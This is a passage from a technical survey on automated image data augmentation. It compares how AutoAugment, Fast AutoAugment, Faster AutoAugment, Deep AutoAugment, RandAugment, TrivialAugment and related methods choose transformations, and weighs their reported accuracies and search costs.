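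In a car-counting task with simulated test images, the learned settings worked as well as the settings that had generated the test set, even when the search started from a deliberately bad point. Datasets of only 20 images per draw were enough to guide the search. In a task where each pixel had to be assigned a category, the learned settings did better than those that had generated the validation data. Training data that imitate the target distribution are therefore not always the best data to train on, so methods that choose augmentations by their resemblance to the target may miss better ones.

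The most demanding test used real street photographs from the KITTI collection for validation and testing, while all training images came from the simulator. Ruiz and colleagues measured how well the predicted car regions overlapped the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learned settings scored 0.579, against 0.480 for random settings. Random search, which trained 600 networks with different settings and kept the one with the best validation score, scored 0.407. The selected network may have done worse than training on random settings because its high validation score was partly luck, or because variety in the training data matters more than any single setting. The paper gives no error bars. Training on 982 real annotated photographs scored 0.778, so the learned settings closed only about a third of the gap between random settings and real data.

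Unlike AutoAugment's reward, this reward is measured in an environment that the training images don't show. It can guide the simulator towards real streets because someone has already labelled photographs of them. The reward is still an average over those photographs, so a rare kind of street would have little influence on it.

*AutoSimulate* (2020) later made this type of search faster by using approximations that lose some accuracy. *Task2Sim* (2021) made it more general by training one model to output simulator settings for each new task. It also uses REINFORCE, and the reward is the accuracy on the task after pre-training on simulated images.

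### Choosing the strength for each image

Reinforcement learning is now one of several ways to search for augmentations. *Beyond Cropping and Rotation* (2026) lists it alongside gradient-based, Bayesian and evolutionary methods. Much of the newer work drops the separate search phase and adapts the augmentation while the final network trains, which also allows each image to be treated differently. AutoAugment, by contrast, draws from the same 25 sub-policies for every image, regardless of the image's difficulty or the stage of training.

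Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AdaAugment*, which became a journal article in 2025, use reinforcement learning to set a magnitude $m$ between 0 and 1 for each image. The operation itself is random. A small actor network chooses $m$ from the main network's internal features for the image, and a critic network estimates how much future reward to expect, which serves as a baseline. For each image, the program computes the loss without augmentation ($L_{\text{none}}$), at full strength ($L_{\text{full}}$) and at the chosen strength ($L_{\text{ada}}$). The reward is

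$$r=\lambda\,(L_{\text{full}}-L_{\text{ada}})+(1-\lambda)\,(L_{\text{ada}}-L_{\text{none}})$$

where $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0 during training. It contains no validation accuracy, only losses on training images. The first term favours mild augmentation and the second favours strong augmentation, which is meant to prevent underfitting early on and overfitting later.

Only $L_{\text{ada}}$ depends on the chosen magnitude, and its coefficient in the immediate reward is $1-2\lambda$. The reward is therefore highest for the magnitude with the lowest loss when λ is above ½, and for the magnitude with the highest loss when λ is below ½, which brings the method closer to worst-case training. A preset schedule for λ determines when the reward switches from favoring weak augmentation to favoring strong augmentation, and feedback from the network mainly affects how the strength differs between images.

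AdaAugment's actor and critic add less than half a GPU hour to a training run on CIFAR-10, whereas AutoAugment's search took 5,000 GPU hours. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues report 78.2% accuracy with AdaAugment, 77.6% with AutoAugment and 77.1% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks reached 97.41% with AdaAugment and 97.30% with AutoAugment. Cubuk and colleagues had reported a 2.5% error (97.5% accuracy) with AutoAugment for a network of the same design. Differences this small may depend more on the training set-up than on the augmentation.

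Other methods choose both the operations and their strength for each image. *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a policy network that is rewarded for raising the detector's loss. The paper also describes AdaAug, an earlier method that adapts its policy to each class or image by minimising the validation loss, which is closer to AutoAugment's objective.

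Some recent methods adapt the augmentation during training without reinforcement learning. *Ctrl-A* (2026) adjusts augmentation strength with a control loop. *ActiveAugment* (2026) scores several transformed versions of each image by multiplying the network's uncertainty about each version by how far that version shifts the network's internal features, then trains on the highest-scoring versions. It reports consistently better accuracy than AutoAugment, especially with few labels, but its tests use controlled shifts that are themselves augmentations. A network that does well on flipped or noisy copies of familiar images may still fail on images from a new environment that such operations cannot reproduce.

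## How does density matching choose augmentations without retraining?

AutoAugment's search takes thousands of GPU hours because it trains a new child model for every policy it tries. In *Fast AutoAugment*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2019) remove that step. They train a network once, keep its weights fixed, and score each policy by how well the network classifies images transformed by the policy. They call this density matching because they take a good score as a sign that the transformed images are distributed like the network's training images.

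### Scoring a policy with a fixed network

The method splits the labelled training images into two parts, $D_M$ and $D_A$. A network trains on $D_M$, which gives it the weights $\theta^{*}$. The program then applies a candidate policy $\pi$ to the images in $D_A$, keeps their labels, and measures the network's accuracy on the result. The search looks for

$$\pi^{*}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\ \mathrm{accuracy}\bigl(\theta^{*};\,\pi(D_A)\bigr)$$

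The weights don't depend on the policy, so scoring a policy only means running the transformed images through the network.

The paper describes the fixed network as trained without any augmentation in one passage and with default operations in another. The difference could affect the scores, because a network trained on mirrored images will classify mirrored images better.

Lim and colleagues justify the objective by treating augmented images as missing data points. Because a training set is a finite sample, it lacks many images it could have included, and a good policy would turn existing images into plausible substitutes for the missing ones.

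### Two hundred trials at a time

The search space is almost the same as AutoAugment's, except that probabilities and magnitudes can take any value between 0 and 1 instead of one of 10 or 11 fixed values.

A Bayesian optimiser chooses which policies to try. It uses the results of earlier trials to predict the loss of untested policies, and then picks a promising one. (The objective above is stated in terms of accuracy, but the program minimises the loss.) Its criterion is called expected improvement:

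$$\mathrm{EI}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\bigl(L(\pi)-L^{\dagger},\,0\bigr)\right]$$

Here $L(\pi)$ is the fixed network's loss on $\pi(D_A)$, which is uncertain until the program measures it. The threshold $L^{\dagger}$ is a quantile of the losses measured so far. The quantity is never positive when written this way, and the most promising policy has the most negative value.

Suppose the threshold is 0.50. The optimiser predicts that policy A will have a loss of exactly 0.48, and that policy B will have a loss of either 0.40 or 0.60 with equal probability. A's expected improvement is −0.02. B's is −0.05, because its loss has an even chance of being 0.10 below the threshold, and a loss above the threshold counts as zero. The optimiser therefore tries B, even though B's expected loss is higher. This rule leads it to explore settings whose losses are uncertain.

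The program uses a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which divides earlier trials into good and bad ones at the threshold. It estimates the distribution of settings in each group, then proposes settings that are common among the good trials and rare among the bad ones.

Lim and colleagues split the data into $D_M$ and $D_A$ five times, with the same class proportions each time, and train one network per split. For each split they run two searches of 200 trials and keep the ten best policies from each search. The search therefore trains five networks and scores 2,000 policies, whereas AutoAugment trained about 15,000 child models. They then merge the 100 selected policies into one and use it to train a new network from scratch on the full training set.

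### Search times and error rates

The search took 3.5 GPU hours for CIFAR-10, 1.5 for SVHN and 450 for ImageNet, compared with 5,000, 1,000 and 15,000 for AutoAugment. Lim and colleagues used NVIDIA's V100, which is faster than the P100 used for AutoAugment, but the hardware can account for only a small part of the difference.

The search that took 3.5 hours used a small network and 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the same number as AutoAugment's search. Because density matching requires training so few networks, it can also search directly with the final network and all the data. This took 780 GPU hours for PyramidNet, the largest network.

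The table shows error rates in per cent. Where the last column has two numbers, the first is for policies transferred from the small CIFAR-10 search and the second is for a direct search.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary augmentation | With Cutout | AutoAugment | Fast AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-40-2 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 / 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 / 1.7 |
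| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-40-2 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 20.7 | 20.7 / 20.6 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 14.0 | 12.2 | 10.7 | 11.9 / 11.7 |
| SVHN, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.7 | – | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-200 | 21.5 | – | 20.0 | 19.4 |

Fast AutoAugment was about as good as AutoAugment for small networks, and better for the larger network on ImageNet. It was slightly worse on CIFAR-100 for every network except the smallest. Lim and colleagues suspect the search was too short or the fixed networks had trained for too long. The error fell as they added sub-policies, up to about 100 or 125, four or five times as many as AutoAugment uses.

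Fast AutoAugment also ran a separate search for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, which would have been impractical with AutoAugment. Searching by class reduced one network's error only slightly, from 17.3% to 17.2%.

### Pasting small objects into aerial photographs

The same procedure works with other operations and other tasks. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation For Small Object using Fast AutoAugment*, used it to improve small-object detection in DOTA, a collection of satellite and aerial images. Their three operations copy one, several or all of the small objects in an image and paste the copies at random places in the same image where they don't cover other objects. The search chooses the operation, its probability, and whether to paste once, twice or three times.

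They report average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed objects and false alarms. For objects of up to 32 by 32 pixels, one detector's score rose by about 20%, from 0.402 to 0.485. Much of this gain came from pasting, since the best hand-tuned policy from an earlier paper had already reached 0.461. The same detector's score for large objects fell from 0.591 to 0.573, although the score of a second, weaker detector rose.

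The pasted objects often have unnatural edges, and random placement can put them where they would never appear. This makes the operations doubtful as interventions, but they still helped. They also change how often small objects appear in the training data, which may explain much of the gain.

### Accuracy as a substitute for similarity

Density matching uses the network's accuracy in place of a direct comparison between the two distributions of images. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and Lim and colleagues consider it impractical to make that comparison for every candidate policy. Despite the method's name, the only densities it estimates are those of the policy settings, inside the optimiser, not those of the images.

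Accuracy reflects only differences that affect the network's predictions. If every training photograph is in colour but the network ignores colour, converting images to greyscale leaves its accuracy unchanged. This is partly an advantage, because irrelevant differences don't count. Accuracy also depends on the labels, so it falls when a rotation turns a 6 into a 9, a change that Ratner and colleagues' label-free discriminator could not detect.

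The disadvantage is that the objective favours transformations that the network already handles. The search selects transformations with the lowest loss, whereas adversarial training selects perturbations with the highest. If changes in lighting make the network fail, they lower the score of any policy that contains them, even though they may be the changes that the network should learn to tolerate.

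On Colored MNIST, random changes of hue would lower AutoAugment's reward by about ten points of accuracy. Density matching would discourage them more strongly. A fixed network that relied only on colour would drop from 85% accuracy to about 50%, because it can't learn to use the digits' shapes instead, as a child model can.

### The pull towards "no change"

A trained network often performs best on untransformed images, and the search space includes the option of leaving images unchanged. A sub-policy that applies its two operations with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ leaves the image unchanged with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

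Suppose the fixed network has an average loss of 0.30 on unchanged images and 0.50 on rotated ones (the numbers are invented). A policy that rotates images with probability $p$ has an expected loss of

$$(1-p)\times0.30+p\times0.50=0.30+0.20\,p$$

which is lowest at $p=0$. With two operations, the expected loss is a weighted average of the losses for the four possible results, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The loss of a whole policy is in turn the average over its sub-policies. A perfect optimiser would therefore find the single transformation with the lowest loss and apply it every time, in every sub-policy. This might be "no change", or some fixed adjustment that happens to suit the network, such as slightly higher contrast. In either case the policy would have no variety, apart from randomness inside an operation, such as the position of Cutout's square.

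Lim and colleagues' objective has no term that rewards variety or change, the kind of term that Ratner and colleagues needed to stop their generator from undoing its own transformations. Fast AutoAugment seems to avoid settling on policies that barely change the images because its search is far from perfect. A policy has ten operations, each with a type, a probability and a magnitude, so the search has only 200 trials to choose 30 settings. The first trials draw the probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, a sub-policy then leaves the image unchanged a quarter of the time, and the chance that all ten probabilities are below 0.1 is one in ten billion. The program also keeps the ten best policies from each search, not just the best one, and merges the results of ten searches.

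Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared several published policies in *Deep AutoAugment* and found that Fast AutoAugment's magnitudes are evenly distributed. This suggests that the search did not drift towards weak transformations, and perhaps that it stayed close to its random starting points. Lim and colleagues found that changing the number of trials or the optimiser's settings did not significantly improve final accuracy. If the variety comes from the search's imperfections, a better optimiser could make the policies worse.

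### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, tested directly whether similarity predicts which augmentations are useful. They define the affinity of an augmentation $a$ as

$$\mathrm{affinity}(a)=\mathrm{accuracy}\bigl(m;\,a(D_{\text{val}})\bigr)-\mathrm{accuracy}\bigl(m;\,D_{\text{val}}\bigr)$$

where $m$ is a model trained on unaugmented data. An affinity of zero means that the augmentation does not affect the model's accuracy, and a negative value means that it lowers it. The second accuracy is the same for every augmentation, so ranking augmentations by affinity is the same as ranking them by Fast AutoAugment's objective.

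They measured 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, most of them single operations, and trained models with each. Among the augmentations that improved test accuracy, affinity poorly predicted the size of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, rotating half the images by 45 degrees lowered the accuracy of the unaugmented model by more than 15 percentage points, and so did Cutout. Yet training with either raised test accuracy more than two points above the 89.7% baseline. A search by affinity alone would rank both far below an augmentation that does nothing.

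In another experiment, they rotated images by 60 degrees and varied the probability of applying the rotation from 10% to 90%. Affinity fell linearly as the probability rose, as the calculation above implies. Choosing by affinity would therefore have selected 10%, but test accuracy was highest at an intermediate probability.

According to Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, the missing factor is diversity, which they measure by the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation, because more varied data are harder to fit. Diversity alone doesn't predict accuracy either, because an operation that ruins the images also makes them hard to fit. The two measures predict accuracy better together. Among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity consistently performed better, and among those with similar affinity, those with higher diversity generally did.

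They also found that an augmentation improves accuracy only if it increases the number of distinct training images. Applying a single fixed transformation every time would maximise Fast AutoAugment's objective but would not increase that number.

Diversity is hard to add to a fast search, however, because measuring it requires training a model with each augmentation, which density matching avoids. *DivAug* (2021) also observes that diversity and affinity conflict to some extent, since methods that produce more varied images tend to have lower affinity. The paper suggests that there may be a best balance between the two and leaves how to reach it to future work.

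Some augmentations that were harmful overall became helpful when training switched to unaugmented images partway through. A fixed score for an augmentation can't capture this, because the benefit depends on when training uses it. All these results concern accuracy on ordinary test images, so they show that similarity is an incomplete guide even when the environment stays the same.

### Similarity judged by a critic

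Hataya, Zdenek and colleagues (2019), in *Faster AutoAugment*, replaced the trial-and-error search with gradient descent. They measure similarity by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the examples of one distribution to turn it into the other. An equivalent definition makes the distance easier to estimate:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{d}\ \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{P}[d(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[d(x)]\bigr)$$

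The function $d$ gives each image a score, and the supremum is over all functions whose scores for any two images differ by no more than the distance between those images. A network called the critic learns such a function. It is trained to score original images higher than augmented ones, while the policy is trained to reduce the difference. A second term, with a weight of 0.1, is a classifier's loss on the images, which discourages transformations that make one class look like another.

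Gradient descent on the policy requires derivatives with respect to its settings, and many of the operations have none. Hataya and colleagues use a different approximation for each kind of setting:

- For the probability of an operation $O$, they write the result as $b\,O(x)+(1-b)\,x$. Normally $b$ would be 0 or 1, which has no useful derivative. They draw it from a smooth distribution that is nearly always close to 0 or 1.
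- Some magnitudes come in steps, such as the number of bits per pixel. The program applies the true operation but treats the derivative of each pixel with respect to the magnitude as 1.
- To choose between operations, the program applies all of them and takes a weighted sum of the resulting images. It learns the weights, and after the search it uses them as probabilities for drawing a single operation.

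The search took 0.23 GPU hours for CIFAR-10, 0.061 for SVHN and 2.3 for ImageNet on a V100. Error rates were close to AutoAugment's on CIFAR-10 and somewhat higher on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the error fell from 24.1% to 23.5%. This is an improvement of 0.6 points, not the 1.0% stated in the text, and is about half the gain of AutoAugment and Fast AutoAugment. On CIFAR-10, the error was 2.6% with trained policies and 2.7% with randomly initialised policies, which involved no search.

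Minimising the distance between distributions also favours "no change", since the distance between the original distribution and itself is zero. When Hataya and colleagues searched with all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 instead of 4,000, the error rose from 3.7% to 4.1%. They attribute the rise to the policy having too few sub-policies, and a search with 80 sub-policies did bring the error back down to 3.8%. But a longer search on more data may also have brought the policy closer to "no change".

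### Similarity of gradients

Zheng and colleagues chose an objective for which "no change" is not automatically the best answer. They compare the effects of two sets of images on training. The first is one image $x$ augmented many times, and the second is a batch of different, unaugmented images. Let $g(x,\pi)$ be the average gradient of the loss over the augmented copies and $v$ the average gradient over the batch. The policy should maximise the cosine of the angle between them:

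$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{v^{\top}g(x,\pi)}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert g(x,\pi)\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the augmented copies would move the network's weights in the same direction as the batch of real images.

Variety can help, as an invented example with two weights shows. Suppose the batch's gradient is $(1,1)$, the unchanged image gives $(1,0)$, and a recoloured copy gives $(0,1)$. Either version alone has a cosine of about 0.71 with the batch's gradient. If the policy recolours the image half the time, the average gradient is $(0.5,0.5)$ and the cosine is 1. A mixture can have a higher cosine than any of its components because the average gradient can point in a different direction from all of them. The expected loss in Fast AutoAugment, by contrast, is never better for a mixture than for its best component.

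The method builds the policy one layer at a time, keeping earlier layers fixed while it optimises each new one. Each layer assigns probabilities to 139 combinations of operation and magnitude, including one that leaves the image unchanged. The reward for each transformation is its average contribution to the cosine over 16 images minus the standard deviation of those contributions, so transformations that help some images and harm others score poorly.

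On both CIFAR and ImageNet, "no change" became dominant in the sixth layer. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a sign that the policy is complete, and adding a sixth layer didn't improve accuracy on CIFAR. Their search also covers flips, crops and Cutout, which the other methods apply by default.

The table compares the methods' search times and error rates in percent. The error rates are for Wide-ResNet-28-10 on the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

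| Method | GPU hours, CIFAR-10 | GPU hours, ImageNet | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-100 | Error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.6 | 17.1 | 22.4 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 3.5 | 450 | 2.7 | 17.3 | 22.4 |
| Faster AutoAugment | 0.23 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 17.3 | 23.5 |
| Deep AutoAugment | 9 | 96 | 2.4 | 16.0 | 21.7 |

Deep AutoAugment has the lowest errors here, but not for every network. With a Shake-Shake network on CIFAR-100, it reached 85.2% accuracy, against 85.7% for AutoAugment. Its policies also apply five layers of operations, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the objective rather than the longer sequences. A version with one searched layer, combined with the default augmentations, was only 0.22 points less accurate on ImageNet, which suggests that the gain comes more from the objective.

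### Matching a simulator to real photographs

All these searches compare augmented images with other images from the same source. *Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019) instead matches simulated scenes to real photographs. Hand-written rules first produce a scene, such as a road with lanes, cars and houses. A neural network then changes the objects' attributes, such as their positions and orientations, but not the scene's structure. A graphics engine renders the image and supplies the correct labels.

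The measure of similarity is the maximum mean discrepancy. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and a function $k$ gives every pair of images a score that is higher the closer their features are. If $\bar k$ is the average score over pairs, the squared discrepancy is

$$\bar k(\text{rendered},\text{rendered})+\bar k(\text{real},\text{real})-2\,\bar k(\text{rendered},\text{real})$$

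The measured difference between the rendered and real images is close to zero when images from the two sets are as similar to each other as images within each set are. The program estimates how to reduce this difference by changing each attribute slightly, rendering the scene again and measuring how the pixels change. This stage needs no labels for the real photographs. If a small labelled set is available, the program can also use REINFORCE to reward the accuracy of a network trained on the rendered images.

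Kar and colleagues report that their method improves performance on the final task over the hand-written rules alone. Leaving the scenes unchanged does not give a perfect match here, because the unmodified scenes differ from the real photographs. Resemblance is also a more sensible aim, since the photographs can come from the environment where the model will be used. If that environment is Tokyo and the simulator's default scenes imitate Karlsruhe, matching makes the training scenes more like Tokyo. This requires existing photographs of the environment, and the scenes can change only within the range that the rules allow.

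### What similarity guarantees

Kua and Song (2026) prove in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* how much harm can come from adding images that differ from the real ones. They study images from generative models, but the result holds for any second source of labelled images, including transformed photographs.

Let $P$ be the distribution of real examples and $G$ that of generated ones. Their total variation distance, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,G)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $G$ give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. Suppose a share $s$ of the training examples is generated, and the loss is between 0 and $M$. Let $f_P$ be the classifier with the lowest risk on $P$, and $f_{\text{mix}}$ the one with the lowest risk on the mixture. Kua and Song show that the risk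 of $f_{\text{mix}}$ on real examples exceeds that of $f_P$ by at most

$$2\,s\,M\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,G)$$

With equal amounts of real and generated data ($s=\tfrac12$), losses between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.1, training on the mixture adds at most 0.1 to the risk on $P$. Any classifier's risks on $P$ and $G$ differ by at most 0.1, so its risks on $P$ and the mixture differ by at most 0.05, because half of the mixture is real. Since $f_{\text{mix}}$ is at least as good as $f_P$ on the mixture, it can be worse on $P$ by at most $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1$, with each classifier contributing 0.05. If $f_P$ misclassifies 5% of real images, $f_{\text{mix}}$ misclassifies at most 15%.

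This version assumes training finds the best possible classifier for each distribution. For finite data, Kua and Song add terms, one of which shrinks as the generated examples enlarge the training set. They use the full bound to explain trends and don't claim it predicts accuracy.

For ordinary augmentations, the bound is often uninformative. If every real photograph is in colour and every added copy is greyscale, the total variation distance is 1, so the bound allows an added risk of up to 1, even though the greyscale copies may do no harm in practice. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, is small when the changes to the images are barely noticeable. *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein, 2026) proves a similar bound using this distance, provided that the loss changes gradually with the input. For any fixed classifier, the risk on the mixture differs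 from the risk on the real data by at most the product of the share of generated examples, the average Wasserstein distance and the loss's maximum rate of change.

If the accuracy of the fixed network in Fast AutoAugment drops by 10 percentage points, this proves that the total variation distance is at least 0.1. The distance can still be large when accuracy doesn't drop, as the greyscale images show, so the network can't be used to confirm that the distance is small. Kua and Song measure the difference in accuracy for each of their classifiers and use the largest as a lower limit on the distance. On five of their six datasets, generators with a larger lower limit tended to help less.

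Their comparison with ordinary augmentation, however, suggests that added images can improve accuracy even when they resemble the real ones less closely. They measured resemblance with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares features from a pretrained network and is lower for more similar sets. On CIFAR-10, the distance was 37.5 for transformed photographs and between 6.7 and 11.0 for images from the three best generators. Yet adding transformed photographs achieved most of the largest accuracy gains from generated images, without training a generator.

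Abeykoon and colleagues also found that generated data that more closely resembled the real data did not lead to better classifiers. They compared two generators on tables of credit-card and forest data. On the credit-card data, one generator's Wasserstein distance from the real data was about a seventh of the other's, but the resulting classifiers were about equally good. On the forest data, the generator with the smaller distance led to slightly worse classifiers. The differences were not statistically significant, but a test with only three random seeds could hardly have detected any.

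Both bounds concern risk on the original distribution, $P$. Suppose $P$ consists entirely of kitchen photographs. If the total variation distance is 0.1, at most 10% of the added images can show bedrooms, so bedrooms make up at most 5% of an equal mixture of original and added images. If the match is perfect, the added images contain no bedrooms and the added risk on kitchens is zero. A classifier that gets every object in a bedroom wrong can still satisfy the bound, because those errors don't affect the risk on $P$. Extending the bound to bedrooms would mean adding the distance between the kitchen and bedroom distributions, which is 1. The extended bound would then be uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

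## Does searching beat choosing augmentations at random?

A 28-layer network (Wide-ResNet-28-10) trained with AutoAugment's policy reaches 97.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To see how much of that accuracy depends on the search, Cubuk and colleagues trained the same network with two randomised versions of the policy. One kept the operations but drew their probabilities and magnitudes at random, and the other drew the operations at random too. The results for both versions are averages over 20 training runs.

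| Augmentation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 96.1 |
| Flips, crops and Cutout | 96.9 |
| Fully random policy | 96.9 |
| Searched operations, random probabilities and magnitudes | 97.0 |
| Searched policy | 97.4 |

Cubuk and colleagues conclude that even random policies improve on the baseline, but this is true only of the baseline with just flips and crops. Their usual training procedure adds Cutout to the policy, and Cutout alone gives 96.9% accuracy, so the random policies seem to have added nothing. On this evidence, the search adds about half a percentage point, or about 50 of the 10,000 test images.

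The ablation tests a limited kind of randomness, though. Each random policy was a fixed set of sub-policies whose magnitudes stayed the same throughout training. Later methods draw new operations for every image and do much better.

### RandAugment

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) replaces the 30 choices that define an AutoAugment policy with two whole numbers, $N$ and $M$. For each training image, it draws $N$ operations uniformly at random from a list of 14 and applies them in order, all at strength $M$. The list includes "no change" and omits AutoAugment's Invert, Cutout and SamplePairing. A strength of 10 corresponds to AutoAugment's maximum, such as a 30-degree rotation, but $M$ can be higher. With $N=2$, there are $14^2=196$ equally likely sequences.

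A grid search finds $N$ and $M$ by training the final network once for each combination and keeping the combination with the highest accuracy on held-out images. For CIFAR-100, Cubuk and colleagues tried $N=1$ or 2 and $M=2$, 6, 10 or 14, which took eight training runs. A small network did best with $N=1$ and $M=2$, and a network five times as wide did best with $N=2$ and $M=14$. If the scale extends linearly, those values of $M$ correspond to rotations of 6 and 42 degrees.

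The table gives the accuracies they report, in per cent. They took the Fast AutoAugment figures and some of the others from earlier papers.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary augmentation | Fast AutoAugment | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.1 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| SVHN, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
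| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0 | – | 84.4 | 85.0 |

RandAugment matches the searched policies on most networks and beats them on the largest. In object detection, it came close to AutoAugment, with an average precision of 41.9 against 42.1 on the larger of two networks. AutoAugment's search for that task took about 15,000 GPU hours and could use special operations for the boxes around objects, while RandAugment was tuned by trying six settings.

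RandAugment requires a grid search, with a full training run for each point on the grid, although Yang and colleagues call it the first search-free method.

### TrivialAugment

*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed the grid as well. For each image, it draws one operation from the list and one of 31 strengths, both uniformly at random, and applies the operation at that strength. Only the list and its ranges are left to tune. A photograph of a mug might be rotated by 20 degrees in one pass through the data and slightly brightened in the next.

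Müller and Hutter also retrained several earlier methods with their own code. The table shows accuracies in per cent on Wide-ResNet-28-10, with 95% confidence intervals. "SVHN core" is the house-number dataset without its 531,000 extra, easier images. The "wide" version of TrivialAugment uses the same operations with much larger ranges.

| Policy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN core |
|---|---|---|---|
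| AutoAugment | 97.31 ± 0.22 | 82.91 ± 0.41 | 97.99 ± 0.06 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 97.43 ± 0.09 | 83.27 ± 0.13 | – |
| RandAugment | 97.12 ± 0.14 | 83.10 ± 0.32 | 98.06 ± 0.04 |
| TrivialAugment | 97.46 ± 0.09 | 83.54 ± 0.12 | 98.05 ± 0.02 |
| TrivialAugment, wide | 97.46 ± 0.06 | 84.33 ± 0.17 | 98.11 ± 0.03 |

On CIFAR-10, the differences between TrivialAugment and the two searched policies are within the noise. On CIFAR-100, the wide version of TrivialAugment is clearly ahead. The comparison uses published policies that other people found with different training code, so a fresh search might have done somewhat better.

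In one test, Müller and Hutter ran a new search for RandAugment's settings. They trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 90 combinations of $N$ from 1 to 3 and $M$ from 1 to 30, then trained it again with the best one. RandAugment reached 96.42% accuracy after these 91 training runs, while TrivialAugment reached 96.62% after one.

TrivialAugment scored 97.47% on CIFAR-10 when run with AutoAugment's own list of operations, including Invert and SamplePairing. The fully random policies in AutoAugment's ablation drew on the same list and scored 96.9%. The training code differs slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from TrivialAugment drawing a new operation and strength for every image instead of using a random set fixed in advance.

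### Why the search adds so little

One explanation is that the list of operations matters more than the probabilities a search assigns to them. In *RandAugment*, Cubuk and colleagues trained a small network with random subsets of the 14 operations, without flips, crops or Cutout. On average, adding rotation to a subset raised accuracy by 1.3 points and adding a shear raised it by 0.9, while adding an operation that reduces the number of bits per pixel lowered it by 0.3. Accuracy generally rose with the number of operations. Learning a separate probability for each operation, instead of drawing them all equally often, improved accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 dataset by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

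The results for TrivialAugment fit this explanation. Müller and Hutter found that discarding four of the 14 operations at random had little effect. But widening the ranges raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 0.8 points, more than the gap between AutoAugment and TrivialAugment with the original ranges. A longer list of operations that included blurring and upside-down flips lowered accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

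These methods choose at random only from a list that people have already vetted. Choosing at random from a bad list can be worse than using no augmentation, as Ilse and colleagues found when they used all ten of their operations at once on PACS. But a few invalid images seem tolerable. The wide version of TrivialAugment rotates images by up to 135 degrees, which can turn a 6 into a 9, but it rotates only about 2% of images by more than 90 degrees. It still had the highest accuracy on house numbers.

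A second explanation is the use of small proxy tasks. AutoAugment searched with a small network and 4,000 images, on the assumption that what works there also works for a large network and the full dataset. Cubuk and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of the augmentation on CIFAR-10, with 20 training runs per setting. The best strength rose steadily with the width of the network and with the number of training images. The second trend surprised them, since small datasets are usually thought to need more regularisation (anything that keeps a network from memorising its training data). They suggest that strong distortions may add too much noise relative to the signal when there are few images. Whatever the cause, a policy tuned on a small network and a small dataset will tend to be too weak for large ones.

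In RandAugment's own experiments, AutoAugment beat RandAugment by 0.9 points (87.7% against 86.8%) with the larger network on the 4,000-image version of CIFAR-10, the size AutoAugment had used for its search. On the full dataset, the lead shrank to 0.1 points. The search does seem to help, but its benefit is partly specific to the proxy task. That can't fully explain the small gain on the full dataset, because Lim and colleagues searched directly with the final network and all the data, and gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points over policies from the small search.

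Unequal tuning also distorts the comparisons. RandAugment's settings were tuned on the final network, an advantage AutoAugment did not have. The 96.1% baseline in the RandAugment table equals the accuracy the AutoAugment paper reports for flips and crops alone, but the other methods in the table also used Cutout. Müller and Hutter's default training reached 97.0% on this network, which leaves a gain of about 0.4 points for any of the methods.

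TrivialAugment scored 78.1% on ImageNet and AutoAugment 77.6%, but their baselines differed. Ordinary training scored 77.2% in Müller and Hutter's experiments and 76.3% in the AutoAugment paper, so TrivialAugment gained 0.9 points and AutoAugment 1.3. Müller and Hutter also could not reproduce RandAugment's published scores, despite several attempts. Differences of a few tenths of a point between papers are therefore weak evidence about whether search helps, and the comparisons within a single code base deserve the most weight.

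### Policies that change during training

Defenders of search can reply that a fixed random policy is the wrong baseline, because a network may need weak augmentation early in training and strong augmentation later. In *Population Based Augmentation*, Ho, Liang and colleagues (2019) searched for a schedule of policies instead of a single policy.

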